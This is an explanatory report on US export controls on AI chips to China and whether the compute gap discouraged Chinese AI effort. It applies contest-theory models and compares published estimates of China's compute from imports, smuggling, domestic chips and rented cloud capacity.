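# US chip export controls and Chinese AI: did a compute gap discourage the laggard?

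## What are the US chip controls, and why do they test discouragement?

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips since 2022. It does this through export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad. The controls cover the processors that developers use to build and run AI models, and the machinery that Chinese factories could use to make such processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that grants the licences, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022 and tightened them in 2023 and 2024.

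Contest theory, the part of economics that studies rivals who put in effort to win a prize, predicts that a competitor that falls far enough behind tends to cut its effort, because each extra dollar or hour adds so little to its chance of winning. Economists call this discouragement. Critics of the controls say that China instead escalated, putting in more money and finding new ways to compete. To judge between the two views, one has to measure China's effort (the money, people and chips it committed) separately from the computing power it obtained and the quality of the models it built, because a country can try much harder and still end up with less computing power, or build a good model on a small budget.

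### The hardware

A large AI model is essentially a long list of numbers. Training passes enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the numbers a little each time. Running the model uses the finished numbers to produce answers. Both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which an ordinary computer processor does slowly. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for video games, is faster because it has thousands of small arithmetic units that work side by side. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs by far the most widely used GPUs for AI. People in the field call the computing power available to a developer "compute", and it depends on how many chips the developer has and how fast they are.

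Training a leading AI model takes many chips working at once. Barath Harithas estimates in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 GPUs. The chips must constantly exchange partial results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of their arithmetic, and link speed was central to the first US rule.

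A processor also needs memory that can keep up with it. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory took more than three years to double. Memory is therefore more and more often the bottleneck, and a developer without good HBM cannot make full use of a fast processor. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

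Nvidia designs its processors and relies on TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips for others), to manufacture them. TSMC depends on machines from a few American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers. One of these, ASML in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. China's leading foundry, SMIC, uses an older generation of lithography. In 2022 it reached the 7-nanometre class (a smaller number means a more advanced process). CSIS recounts that it did so by printing each fine pattern in several coarser passes, but this takes more steps per chip. So when Washington began writing its rules, the hardest steps in making an AI chip all took place in the United States or in places friendly to it.

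### October 2022: chips and the tools to make them

In late August 2022, before the October rules, Nvidia and its rival AMD received official notices that limited their shipments of certain chips to China, according to *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The October rule replaced letters to individual companies with a general test. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic speed. The bureau defined this score as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a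 second and so scores 4,992. The bureau said it would review most applications under a presumption of denial, which made the licence requirement close to a ban.

The other half of the package dealt with production inside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the kinds of factory it had in view:

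- factories making logic chips, the kind that compute, with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below;
- factories making DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or less;
- factories making NAND flash, which stores data, with 128 layers or more.

Suppliers needed a licence to ship equipment to such a factory, and American citizens and companies needed one to help it in any other way. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories again faced a presumption of denial. A law firm's commentary on Mondaq stresses how unusual it was for the United States to act alone, against one country, over essentially commercial goods. It also says that officials did not design the rules to affect China's production of older kinds of chip.

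The rule covered only chips that exceeded its limits on both arithmetic speed and link speed, so a chip with slower links escaped control however fast its arithmetic. Nvidia promptly made two such chips, the A800 and H800. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe them as basically the A100 and its successor, the H100, with the link speed cut. The H800 also had weaker 64-bit arithmetic, which matters far more for scientific simulation than for AI. CSIS counts about 790,000 of these chips sold to China before the next rule stopped the trade, with confirmed sales to Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. For the first year, then, a Chinese company that bought from Nvidia lost some link speed but hardly any of the arithmetic it needed for AI, so China's compute shortage began later than October 2022.

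### October 2023: closing the A800 and H800 route

A year later the bureau dropped link speed from the test altogether. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Supercomputing* (2023) kept the old performance score and added a second measure, performance density, to head off new workarounds. Density is the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have bought many small chips, each below 4,800, and combined them to match a forbidden one. Mondaq carries a summary with the exact thresholds for data-centre chips:

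| Performance score | Density | What a sale to China required |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | a licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | a licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | notice to the bureau, which had 25 days to allow the sale or demand a licence |
| 1,600 or more, but under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | the same notice |

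A chip with a performance score of 2,000 on 250 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 8, and the seller needs a licence. At 500 square millimetres the density is 4, and the seller has to notify. At 800 square millimetres the density is 2.5, and the seller can sell the chip freely. Large chips with modest arithmetic performance were therefore still legal to sell, and Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to fit under the new thresholds.

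The second test was harsher than the first. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the B300, Nvidia's most powerful chip of 2025, with the most powerful Nvidia chip that a seller could export under each set of thresholds. The B300 was 3.54 times as powerful as the best exportable chip under the 2022 thresholds, and 23.6 times as powerful under the later ones. They date the later set to 2025, but its limits on processors are those of October 2023. The figures compare single chips at peak speed and leave out memory. The researchers also assume that nobody evades the rules and that no supplier outside American control offers anything comparable, so the figures do not measure the gap between the two countries' total compute.

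The 2023 rule also required a licence for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever in the world it took delivery, so firms could not avoid the controls by buying through foreign subsidiaries. But the bureau only invited public comment on companies that rent out computing power over a network.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defended the short notice officials had given the year before, saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. That is a fair point about tools, but the link-speed condition had given those buyers a year to acquire processors.

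### December 2024: memory and equipment

By the end of 2024, US officials were worrying less about the chips China could buy from Nvidia and more about those it could make itself. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, the package of 2 December 2024 added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software tool and HBM. It also added about 140 companies to the Entity List, the US register of firms that need a licence to receive American goods. Mondaq reports that these included companies that had supported Huawei, the Chinese telecoms group that designs the country's best-known AI chips. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the aim was to impair China's "ability to indigenize" advanced technologies. The National Law Review's *BIS Unveils New Semiconductor Rules Against China* (2024) describes the objectives as slowing China's development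 of advanced AI and restricting the growth of a self-sufficient Chinese semiconductor industry.

The equipment controls relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology. A machine made in a third country could be subject to US licensing because it contained a single chip made with American software or equipment. For some tools, the bureau also abolished the usual allowance for small amounts of American content.

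The memory control applied only to HBM exported as a separate item. Once the memory was packaged with a processor, only the processor's own thresholds counted, so an exportable Nvidia chip could still include good HBM. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that memory meeting the old HBM2 standard also seems to have stayed exportable. The control hurt Chinese chip designers, who had to get the memory separately, more than it hurt Nvidia's Chinese customers.

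### January 2025: a worldwide rule that never took hold

In its last days, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have extended licensing requirements to most of the world and capped the number of advanced chips that many countries could import, in part to keep chips from reaching China through third countries. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

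The earlier controls stayed in force, and their main omission was still remote access. A Chinese developer that could not import a powerful chip could rent one in a foreign data centre. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the controls do not prevent this for users who are not themselves under sanctions. Later decisions to license the H20 and the stronger H200 also changed the limit on direct sales.

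### The aim, and what it has to do with discouragement

Three weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind it. The United States had until then followed a "sliding scale" that required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*, Sullivan (2022) said this was no longer enough for advanced logic and memory chips, and that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

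Under a sliding scale, the technology the laggard is allowed to buy improves as the leader's does, so the gap between them stays about the same. The new rules set a fixed threshold instead. Nvidia's chips have kept improving, so the gap grows every year without further action from Washington. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the stricter thresholds held exports to a level that Nvidia's best chips had passed in 2020.

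The legal justification was narrower than Sullivan's. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons and autonomous systems, and its surveillance of its own citizens. Neither justification requires China to become discouraged. Sullivan described a competitor "willing to devote nearly limitless resources" to overtaking the United States, which does not suggest he expected it to give up. Harithas comes closer to the idea of discouragement in the CSIS essay, where he writes that the goal is to raise the barriers to entry until improvised strategies collapse under their own weight. Even then, the laggard fails because it cannot assemble enough chips, and it may still be trying as hard as ever. A rise in Chinese spending after 2022 would therefore count against contest theory's prediction without showing that the controls had failed to do what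 their designers wanted.

Evidence on discouragement is usually hard to find because a competitor's position depends on its own past effort. A firm that is behind and spends little may have given up, or it may be behind because it never spent much. In the Chinese case, the disadvantage came in large part from outside. American officials made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers on known dates, and what those developers and their government did afterwards bears on whether a large disadvantage makes a laggard give up. The test is weak because much else changed at the same time, starting with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT less than two months after the first rule, which gave Chinese companies a reason to spend more regardless of the controls. The controls also came in stages and had loopholes, so Chinese buyers could prepare for them and partly escape them, and we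 can't observe what China would have done without them.

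## What would discouragement look like, and what would escalation look like?

Chinese spending figures are hard to interpret without an estimate of how much a laggard would cut its effort, which two standard models from contest theory can provide. In both, a leader and a laggard buy compute to compete for a prize worth V, and each pays for its compute whether or not it wins. Before the controls, both pay the same price per unit of compute. The controls multiply the laggard's price by k, so at k = 4 it pays four times as much as the leader for the same computing power.

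Treating a ban as a price is a simplification. A Chinese developer that cannot get a licence for an Nvidia chip can still use a domestic chip, rent one abroad or buy a smuggled one, but doing so takes more money, time or engineering work, and k stands for all of these. The simplification fails if no more chips are available at any price. Spending on chips then falls for lack of supply, so the fall is not evidence of how willing the developer is to compete.

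### The lottery contest

In *Efficient Rent Seeking*, first published in 1980, Tullock (2001) questioned the common assumption that rivals for a prize spend its whole value pursuing it. In the simplest form of his model, the lottery contest, units of compute work like lottery tickets, so a player with 30% of all the compute has a 30% chance of winning.

Let x be the leader's compute and y the laggard's, with unit costs c_L for the leader and c_F for the laggard, or follower. The laggard's expected profit is V·y/(x + y) − c_F·y. It keeps buying until one more unit adds exactly as much to its expected winnings as the unit costs, which happens when V·x/(x + y)² = c_F. The leader stops when V·y/(x + y)² = c_L. Dividing one condition by the other gives c_L·x = c_F·y, so the two players spend the same amount of money. Putting that back into either condition gives the amount:

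spending of each player = V·c_L·c_F/(c_L + c_F)²

With equal costs, each player spends 0.25V. At k = 4, where a dollar buys the laggard only a quarter as much compute as before, each spends 0.16V, or 36% less. The laggard's compute therefore falls by 84%, and its chance of winning drops from 50% to 20%. The leader spends less because it is likely to win even with less effort.

Most of the laggard's lost compute is due to the higher price. If it had kept spending 0.25V, the higher price alone would have cut its compute by 75%. Discouragement accounts for the remaining nine percentage points. A large compute gap is therefore poor evidence that the laggard has given up.

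### The all-pay auction

In the lottery contest, the player with less compute may still win by luck. In the all-pay auction, whoever buys more compute always wins, even if only by one unit. In *The all-pay auction with complete information*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) worked out how rational players behave in this auction and noted that economists use it to model research races. They credit Arye Hillman and John Riley with the result for two unequal players.

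If either player were predictable, its rival would buy slightly more, so each picks an amount at random from a range. Suppose the leader's unit cost is 1, the laggard's is k, and the prize is worth V. The laggard never buys more than V/k units, because beyond that it would pay more than the prize is worth. The leader can therefore guarantee a win by buying V/k, for a profit of V − V/k. It will sometimes buy almost nothing only if that earns the same profit on average, which requires the laggard to stay out with probability 1 − 1/k.

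In the all-pay auction with k = 4, the laggard stays out 75% of the time. When it does enter, it spends V/2 on average, the same as before the controls, so its average spending across all cases falls from V/2 to V/8. In the lottery contest, discouragement instead means that the laggard stays in but spends less.

| Laggard's cost multiple (k) | Lottery: spending | Lottery: compute, against k = 1 | All-pay: chance of staying out | All-pay: average spending | All-pay: average compute, against k = 1 |
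|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25V | 100% | 0% | 0.50V | 100% |
| 2 | 0.22V | 44% | 50% | 0.25V | 25% |
| 4 | 0.16V | 16% | 75% | 0.125V | 6% |
| 10 | 0.08V | 3% | 90% | 0.05V | 1% |

The two models differ most for moderate handicaps. Doubling the laggard's cost cuts its spending by 11% in the lottery contest and by half in the all-pay auction. Both are special cases of one family, in which the leader's chance of winning is xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ). The exponent r, which is 1 in the lottery contest and infinite in the all-pay auction, measures how reliably the bigger spender wins. AI development presumably lies somewhere between, since more compute usually produces a better AI model but doesn't guarantee one.

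### How well the prediction holds up

Laboratory experiments mostly support the claim that weaker players cut back against stronger ones. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reviewed studies of lottery contests, all-pay auctions and other tournaments and found good support for it. The models are much less accurate about how much people spend. In a sample of 30 lottery-contest experiments, average effort was 72% higher than the theory predicts, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than a figure such as 0.16V.

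There is less support for the prediction that the leader also eases off. March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, found that people in a lottery-contest experiment invested less against a stronger opponent than against an equal one, but no less against a weaker one. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, found a similar result in 4,776 professional darts matches, a useful setting because players don't directly interfere with each other's throws. As the gap in ability widened, the weaker player threw worse, even at moderate gaps, and the stronger player threw slightly better. However, darts scores measure performance, which is not quite the same as effort.

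In both models the two sides spend equally on average whatever k is, so the ratio of Chinese to American spending would stay at one even if the laggard were badly discouraged. If leaders don't slacken in practice, discouragement should lower the ratio, which would make it a useful sign.

Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, are more sceptical. They argue that in single-round contests the effect "has no robust theoretical foundation", because in one broad class of models inequality between players can either raise or lower total effort. Their objection is mainly to the idea that inequality lowers the two sides' combined effort, whereas the question for China is how it affects the laggard's own effort. Still, their result is a warning that the two worked examples depend on assumptions, several of which may not hold for China.

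### What would reverse the prediction

The models assume a fixed prize, but the laggard may come to want it more. In the lottery contest at k = 4, raising the prize by one third for the laggard alone restores its spending to 0.25V, though that money still buys only a quarter of the original compute. At k = 9, the prize would have to rise by 80%. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) calls a player's effectiveness "strength" and the value it places on the prize "motivation", and describes contests in which one player's strength exactly offsets the other's motivation. Export controls could themselves raise China's motivation if they convinced Beijing that AI mattered more than it had thought, or that depending on American suppliers was dangerous. Pride may have a similar effect. Sheremeta describes an experiment in which some people spent money to win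 a contest with no prize, and these people also spent more than others when there was a prize.

The prize can also grow for both sides. If V triples while k rises to 4, the laggard's spending rises from 0.25 to 0.48 of the original prize. That is nearly double, but 36% less than it would have been without the controls. Rising Chinese budgets after ChatGPT are therefore compatible with some discouragement, but hardly with Chinese developers giving up.

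Developers might also respond to expensive chips by researching ways to use fewer of them, which economists call induced innovation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a January 2025 Brookings article arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by making engineers learn to do more with limited compute. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the higher price alone. A one per cent gain in efficiency helps a developer as much as one per cent more chips, so it is worth roughly one per cent of the chip bill. In the lottery contest that bill has fallen from 0.25V to 0.16V, so the laggard has less to gain from efficiency than before.

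Research will grow only if it is a close enough substitute for chips to attract the money once spent on them. If researchers can supply the equivalent of a unit of compute at twice its old price, the laggard's effective k is 2 and its spending recovers to 0.22V, all of which goes to research. But if researchers need many chips for their experiments, a chip shortage holds back research as well.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises a further doubt, noting that every developer already has very strong reasons to economise, because better methods get more out of the chips it owns. The leader can also adopt any method the laggard publishes. If both sides become twice as efficient, the odds in the lottery contest stay the same.

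The all-pay auction is the most discouraging model for the laggard because only the winner gets anything. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* explains that when several players compete for a single prize, only the strongest expects a profit, but when they compete for two equal prizes, the two strongest do. A second prize only motivates the laggard if it has to be earned. In a lottery contest between two players, guaranteeing the loser a payment reduces effort because the players then compete only for the difference between winning and losing. A Chinese developer with the world's second-best model therefore still has reason to spend if a third developer could take its customers, but has less reason if a protected home market guarantees those customers.

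Theorists don't agree on whether sharing out the prize raises effort. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, study two players with unequal costs who compete on several fronts. When the prize can depend only on how many fronts each player wins, the rule that produces the most effort splits the prize unless one player wins by a wide enough margin. Baranski and Goel (2024), in *The effect of competition in contests*, find in a different setting that a single prize for the winner produces the most effort when costs are linear. More generally, they find that making prizes more unequal can raise or lower effort, depending on how common efficient contestants are.

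If the contest repeats, the laggard has a reason to invest in lowering its cost multiple, k. Its expected profit in the lottery contest is V/(1 + k)², which is 0.04V at k = 4 and 0.11V at k = 2. Cutting k from 4 to 2 is therefore worth about 0.07V in every later round, and the gain over three rounds is more than the laggard spends on compute in one. A single developer would hesitate to pay for a domestic chip industry because its rivals at home would also get the cheaper chips, but a government can count the gains to all of them. Chinese chip designers have a more direct incentive, because the controls that restrict their access to memory and manufacturing also keep Nvidia's best products out of their home market.

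Such investment may reduce effort in the current round. *Contests with Investment* (Münster, 2006) analyses an all-pay auction in which players can first invest to lower their own costs. If they invest at the same time and don't randomise the amount, they end up with unequal costs, and expected effort in the auction is lower than if they couldn't invest. A laggard that spends less on training models while it builds chip factories may be trying as hard as before.

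The remaining condition is how far behind the laggard is. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, model industries with two firms that are either level or one technological step apart. Tougher competition cuts the profits of level firms, so each does more research to get ahead of the other. A firm that is a step behind already makes no profit, and it does less research because tougher competition makes catching up less rewarding. In their formulas, if a leader keeps half its revenue as profit and a follower cannot copy, moving from full collusion between level firms to none raises a level firm's research rate from 0.71 to 1.00 and lowers a follower's from 0.52 to 0.41.

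Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 firms listed in London between 1973 and 1994. As competition increased, patenting, weighted by citations, first rose and then fell, and the curve was steeper in industries where firms were closely matched in technology. These results support the model for product markets in general. But export controls raise a cost and don't necessarily make competition tougher, so the study is only indirect evidence about them.

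A Chinese developer can be behind OpenAI but level with a rival in Beijing. If two Chinese developers compete for a domestic prize and the controls multiply both their costs by k, then k cancels out of the lottery formula and each still spends 0.25V. In the all-pay auction, average spending also stays at V/2. Both developers buy less compute, but neither has less reason to compete. The controls therefore discourage Chinese firms only if those firms care mainly about beating American ones.

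In the same model, a follower can catch up quickly through easy copying as well as hard work, so a short capability lag is poor evidence of effort. Under full competition, if the follower can copy the leader's technology at a rate of 0.5 without doing any research, its own research rate drops from 0.41 to 0.16, but it catches up at a total rate of 0.66.

### What to look for

If the laggard faces several contests rather than one, it can withdraw from some and concentrate on others. Sheremeta describes experiments with the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide limited budgets among several battles and whoever wins most of them wins the game. Players with the smaller budget tended to abandon some battles and concentrate on the rest, while stronger players spent something on every one. A Chinese developer might similarly leave the largest training runs to American firms and compete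 on price, open-weight models or applications. This would look like discouragement to an observer who tracked only the largest runs, and total spending would not reveal the shift.

Escalation means that the laggard keeps pursuing the original prize by whatever means remain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists several: smuggling, chips that the controls don't cover, cloud access, larger numbers of weaker chips, and a supply chain free of American technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds algorithmic progress that needs little compute. Some of these activities also suit a developer that has switched to a different goal. Efficiency research, for example, can make a model more capable on a fixed number of chips or make a modest model cheap to run, so one has to see how the developer uses the savings to tell whether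 it is escalating.

The signs below concern how much effort Chinese developers made and where they directed it, so they exclude total compute and the size of the capability lag. Each sign is judged against what those developers would probably have done without the controls, given how fast the whole industry was growing.

| Where to look | Discouragement | Escalation | A different contest |
|---|---|---|---|
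| Spending | AI budgets fall, or grow much more slowly than the opportunity would justify | Budgets keep pace or rise faster, despite dearer compute | The total holds up, but money moves from training large models to applications and services |
| Entry and exit | Developers stop training their own models and few newcomers replace them | Established developers stay in and well-funded newcomers join | Developers leave general-purpose models for specialised ones |
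| Frontier training runs | Runs stop growing even when developers could get more chips | Runs grow as far as domestic, rented or smuggled chips allow | Developers accept a place behind the frontier and compete on price or openness |
| Efficiency research | It shrinks along with the chip budget | It grows, and the savings go into more capable models | It grows, and the savings go into cheaper models |
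| Chip investment | Companies and the state put little into replacements for Nvidia | Both fund advanced chips, memory and tools, even at a loss for years | Money goes to older kinds of chip, or to chips for running modest models |

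## How large is the compute gap, and have Chinese models fallen behind with it?

Total compute and the capability lag are poor measures of effort, but they still matter. A laggard that lacks only a few chips has little reason to be discouraged, and one that keeps up without the chips has presumably found another way to compete. Published estimates of the American lead in compute range from about 5:1 to 16:1, largely because analysts count different things.

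### Units, stocks and market shares

Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents so they can add them up. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. By its calculation, an A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100, Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.77, and Nvidia's H20 as 0.15. The 1.5 million H20s that Chinese companies bought therefore equal about 224,000 H100s.

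The unit ignores memory and software. It therefore understates the usefulness of the H20, which has fast memory and is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. It probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which Huawei's 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, well below its rated performance.

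The size of the gap also depends on whether a figure covers everything a country has installed or only what it added in a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the stock at the end of that year was less than a year old. A country that began the year with 15% of the stock and added nothing would have seen its share fall to 5% by the end.

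The Hudson Institute cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The estimate covers only one year's production, so it doesn't measure how much compute each country has. American companies sell their chips all over the world, and China also has chips that it bought, rented, smuggled or made earlier.

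A chip designer's market share is even less informative. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls and, by its chief executive's account, 50% in May 2025. If Chinese companies bought 90 units of compute a year from Nvidia and 10 from Huawei, and a ban then cut the Nvidia purchases to 10, Huawei's share would rise from 10% to 50% without it making any more chips, while the country's total purchases would fall by 80%. Something similar happened in 2025, when Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of compute in China, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes the change to the pause in official Nvidia exports.

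### What China has, and where it comes from

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the compute in the leading AI chips sold in recent years, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70%, about 14 times as much. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. This implies a world total of about 20 million, of which Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million.

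This count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million). ChinaTalk adds about 1 million for rented chips. Including both brings China's total to about 2.7 million and reduces the American lead from 14:1 to about 5:1. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI split of 70% American and 15% Chinese, which gives a similar ratio.

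The sixteenfold lead is in training compute and comes from an October 2026 IFP study, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of the South China Morning Post's coverage. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes it as a lead in AI computing power generally, which looks too broad given the totals above.

ChinaTalk's April estimate breaks the supply down by source:

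| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | 100% |

A companion article in ChinaTalk instead estimated how much compute China's AI workloads require, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts had not shared their numbers beforehand. The second analyst concedes that they could both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

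The sources conflict even on legal imports, supposedly the firmest line in the table. ChinaTalk counts about 237,000 A800s and H800s, while the CSIS essay gives a figure of about 790,000. With the same mix of the two chips, the higher number would add about 360,000 H100-equivalents and raise legal imports by more than three quarters. The two estimates of smuggling are closer to each other. Epoch AI's is higher mainly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers brought in more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in 2025.

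The table's line for Chinese-designed chips includes a good deal of silicon made abroad. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC breached the controls by making about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits) for Huawei through a Chinese intermediary, and equates them with roughly 1 million H100s. Blablová and Rahman put the number at over 2 million dies and note that TSMC maintains it complied with the rules. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, which contain one such die each, and 650,000 910Cs, which contain two, so these chips require about 1.9 million dies. TSMC could have supplied all of them. Adding RAND's 1 million H100 equivalents to the table could therefore count the same chips twice, and much of the compute credited to Chinese designers may come from dies made in Taiwan.

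Remote access is the hardest part of China's compute supply to measure, since cloud companies don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* can only narrow the figure to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. According to the Hindustan Times, IFP attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply to remote access and another fifth to smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, puts remote access at roughly a fifth, down from more than a third in the newsletter's April estimate.

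Most of this disagreement is about how much compute China has at home, because the analysts roughly agree on how much it rents. A quarter of IFP's October total of 4.6 million is about 1.1 million. ChinaTalk's November model has about 1.2 million in rented clusters, and its April estimate had 1 million.

Official Chinese figures offer a partial check on the domestic part. China's AI compute reached 2,592 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) at the end of September 2026, according to 24 Часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian report from a computing conference in Hunan. If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Tao says the official total for 2025 did, it equals about 2.6 million H100s. Subtracting the rented quarter and the smuggled fifth from IFP's 4.6 million also leaves about 2.6 million. The match may be a coincidence,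 but it makes totals of several million more believable than the 1 million in the ownership data.

### The largest sites

A developer training a frontier model needs many chips in one place, so national totals overstate what any one company can use. The rented share in ChinaTalk's November model rises from a fifth to a third when the model is limited to clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

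24 Часа reports that China has 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each. A centre with 10,000 Ascend 910Bs would have the computing power of about 3,400 H100s. By comparison, the lease of Oracle's chips to Tencent that fell through in November 2026 reportedly covered 100,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had access to 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, well over half of ChinaTalk's April estimate for all of China.

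Much larger Chinese sites are planned. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* describes a campus at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia that opened in August 2026 with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, about as much power as all of OpenAI's compute used in 2025. But planned power is a poor guide to compute. The operators still have to fill the site with chips, and by the specifications that Blablová and Rahman list, Huawei's Ascend 910B does less than half as much arithmetic per watt as Nvidia's B200.

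The best Chinese models seem to depend on the chips that ownership data miss. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Chinese companies can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them.

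### Has the ratio widened since 2022?

The gap in compute ownership has widened, at least since 2024. Epoch AI finds that China's share of compute has fallen over time, while the five American companies' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Coverage is weaker before 2023, so the data are not reliable as far back as the first export-control rule.

China's compute still grew enormously. By October 2022 Chinese companies had bought A100s and comparable AMD chips equivalent to about 63,000 H100s, on ChinaTalk's figures, and by April 2026 they had access to the equivalent of 2.8 million. The official total rose by 146% in the year to September 2026, which was slower than the tripling of the world's stock in 2025.

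It is much less clear that the ratio widened once smuggled and rented chips are included. Both channels expanded as the legal one narrowed. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Without a 2022 figure on the same basis, we cannot tell whether five to one is worse for China than its starting position.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the gap is on track to stay the same size. It tentatively estimates that sanctions make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and it cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025. Together, these figures imply that American companies bought about 6.4 times as much compute that year. Most of that difference comes from budgets rather than price. In the lottery contest, a cost multiple of 1.6 would lower the laggard's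 spending by about 5%. On these numbers, the controls explain only a small part of the gap, unless they also held down Chinese budgets in some other way.

### How far behind are the models?

Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* notes that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, even though commentators keep saying China is catching up. The confusion comes partly from how people measure the gap.

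Analysts measure the capability lag by taking the best Chinese model at a given time, finding the first American model that reached the same score, and counting the months between the two releases. Because a single test is a poor measure of general ability, they prefer a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on one scale.

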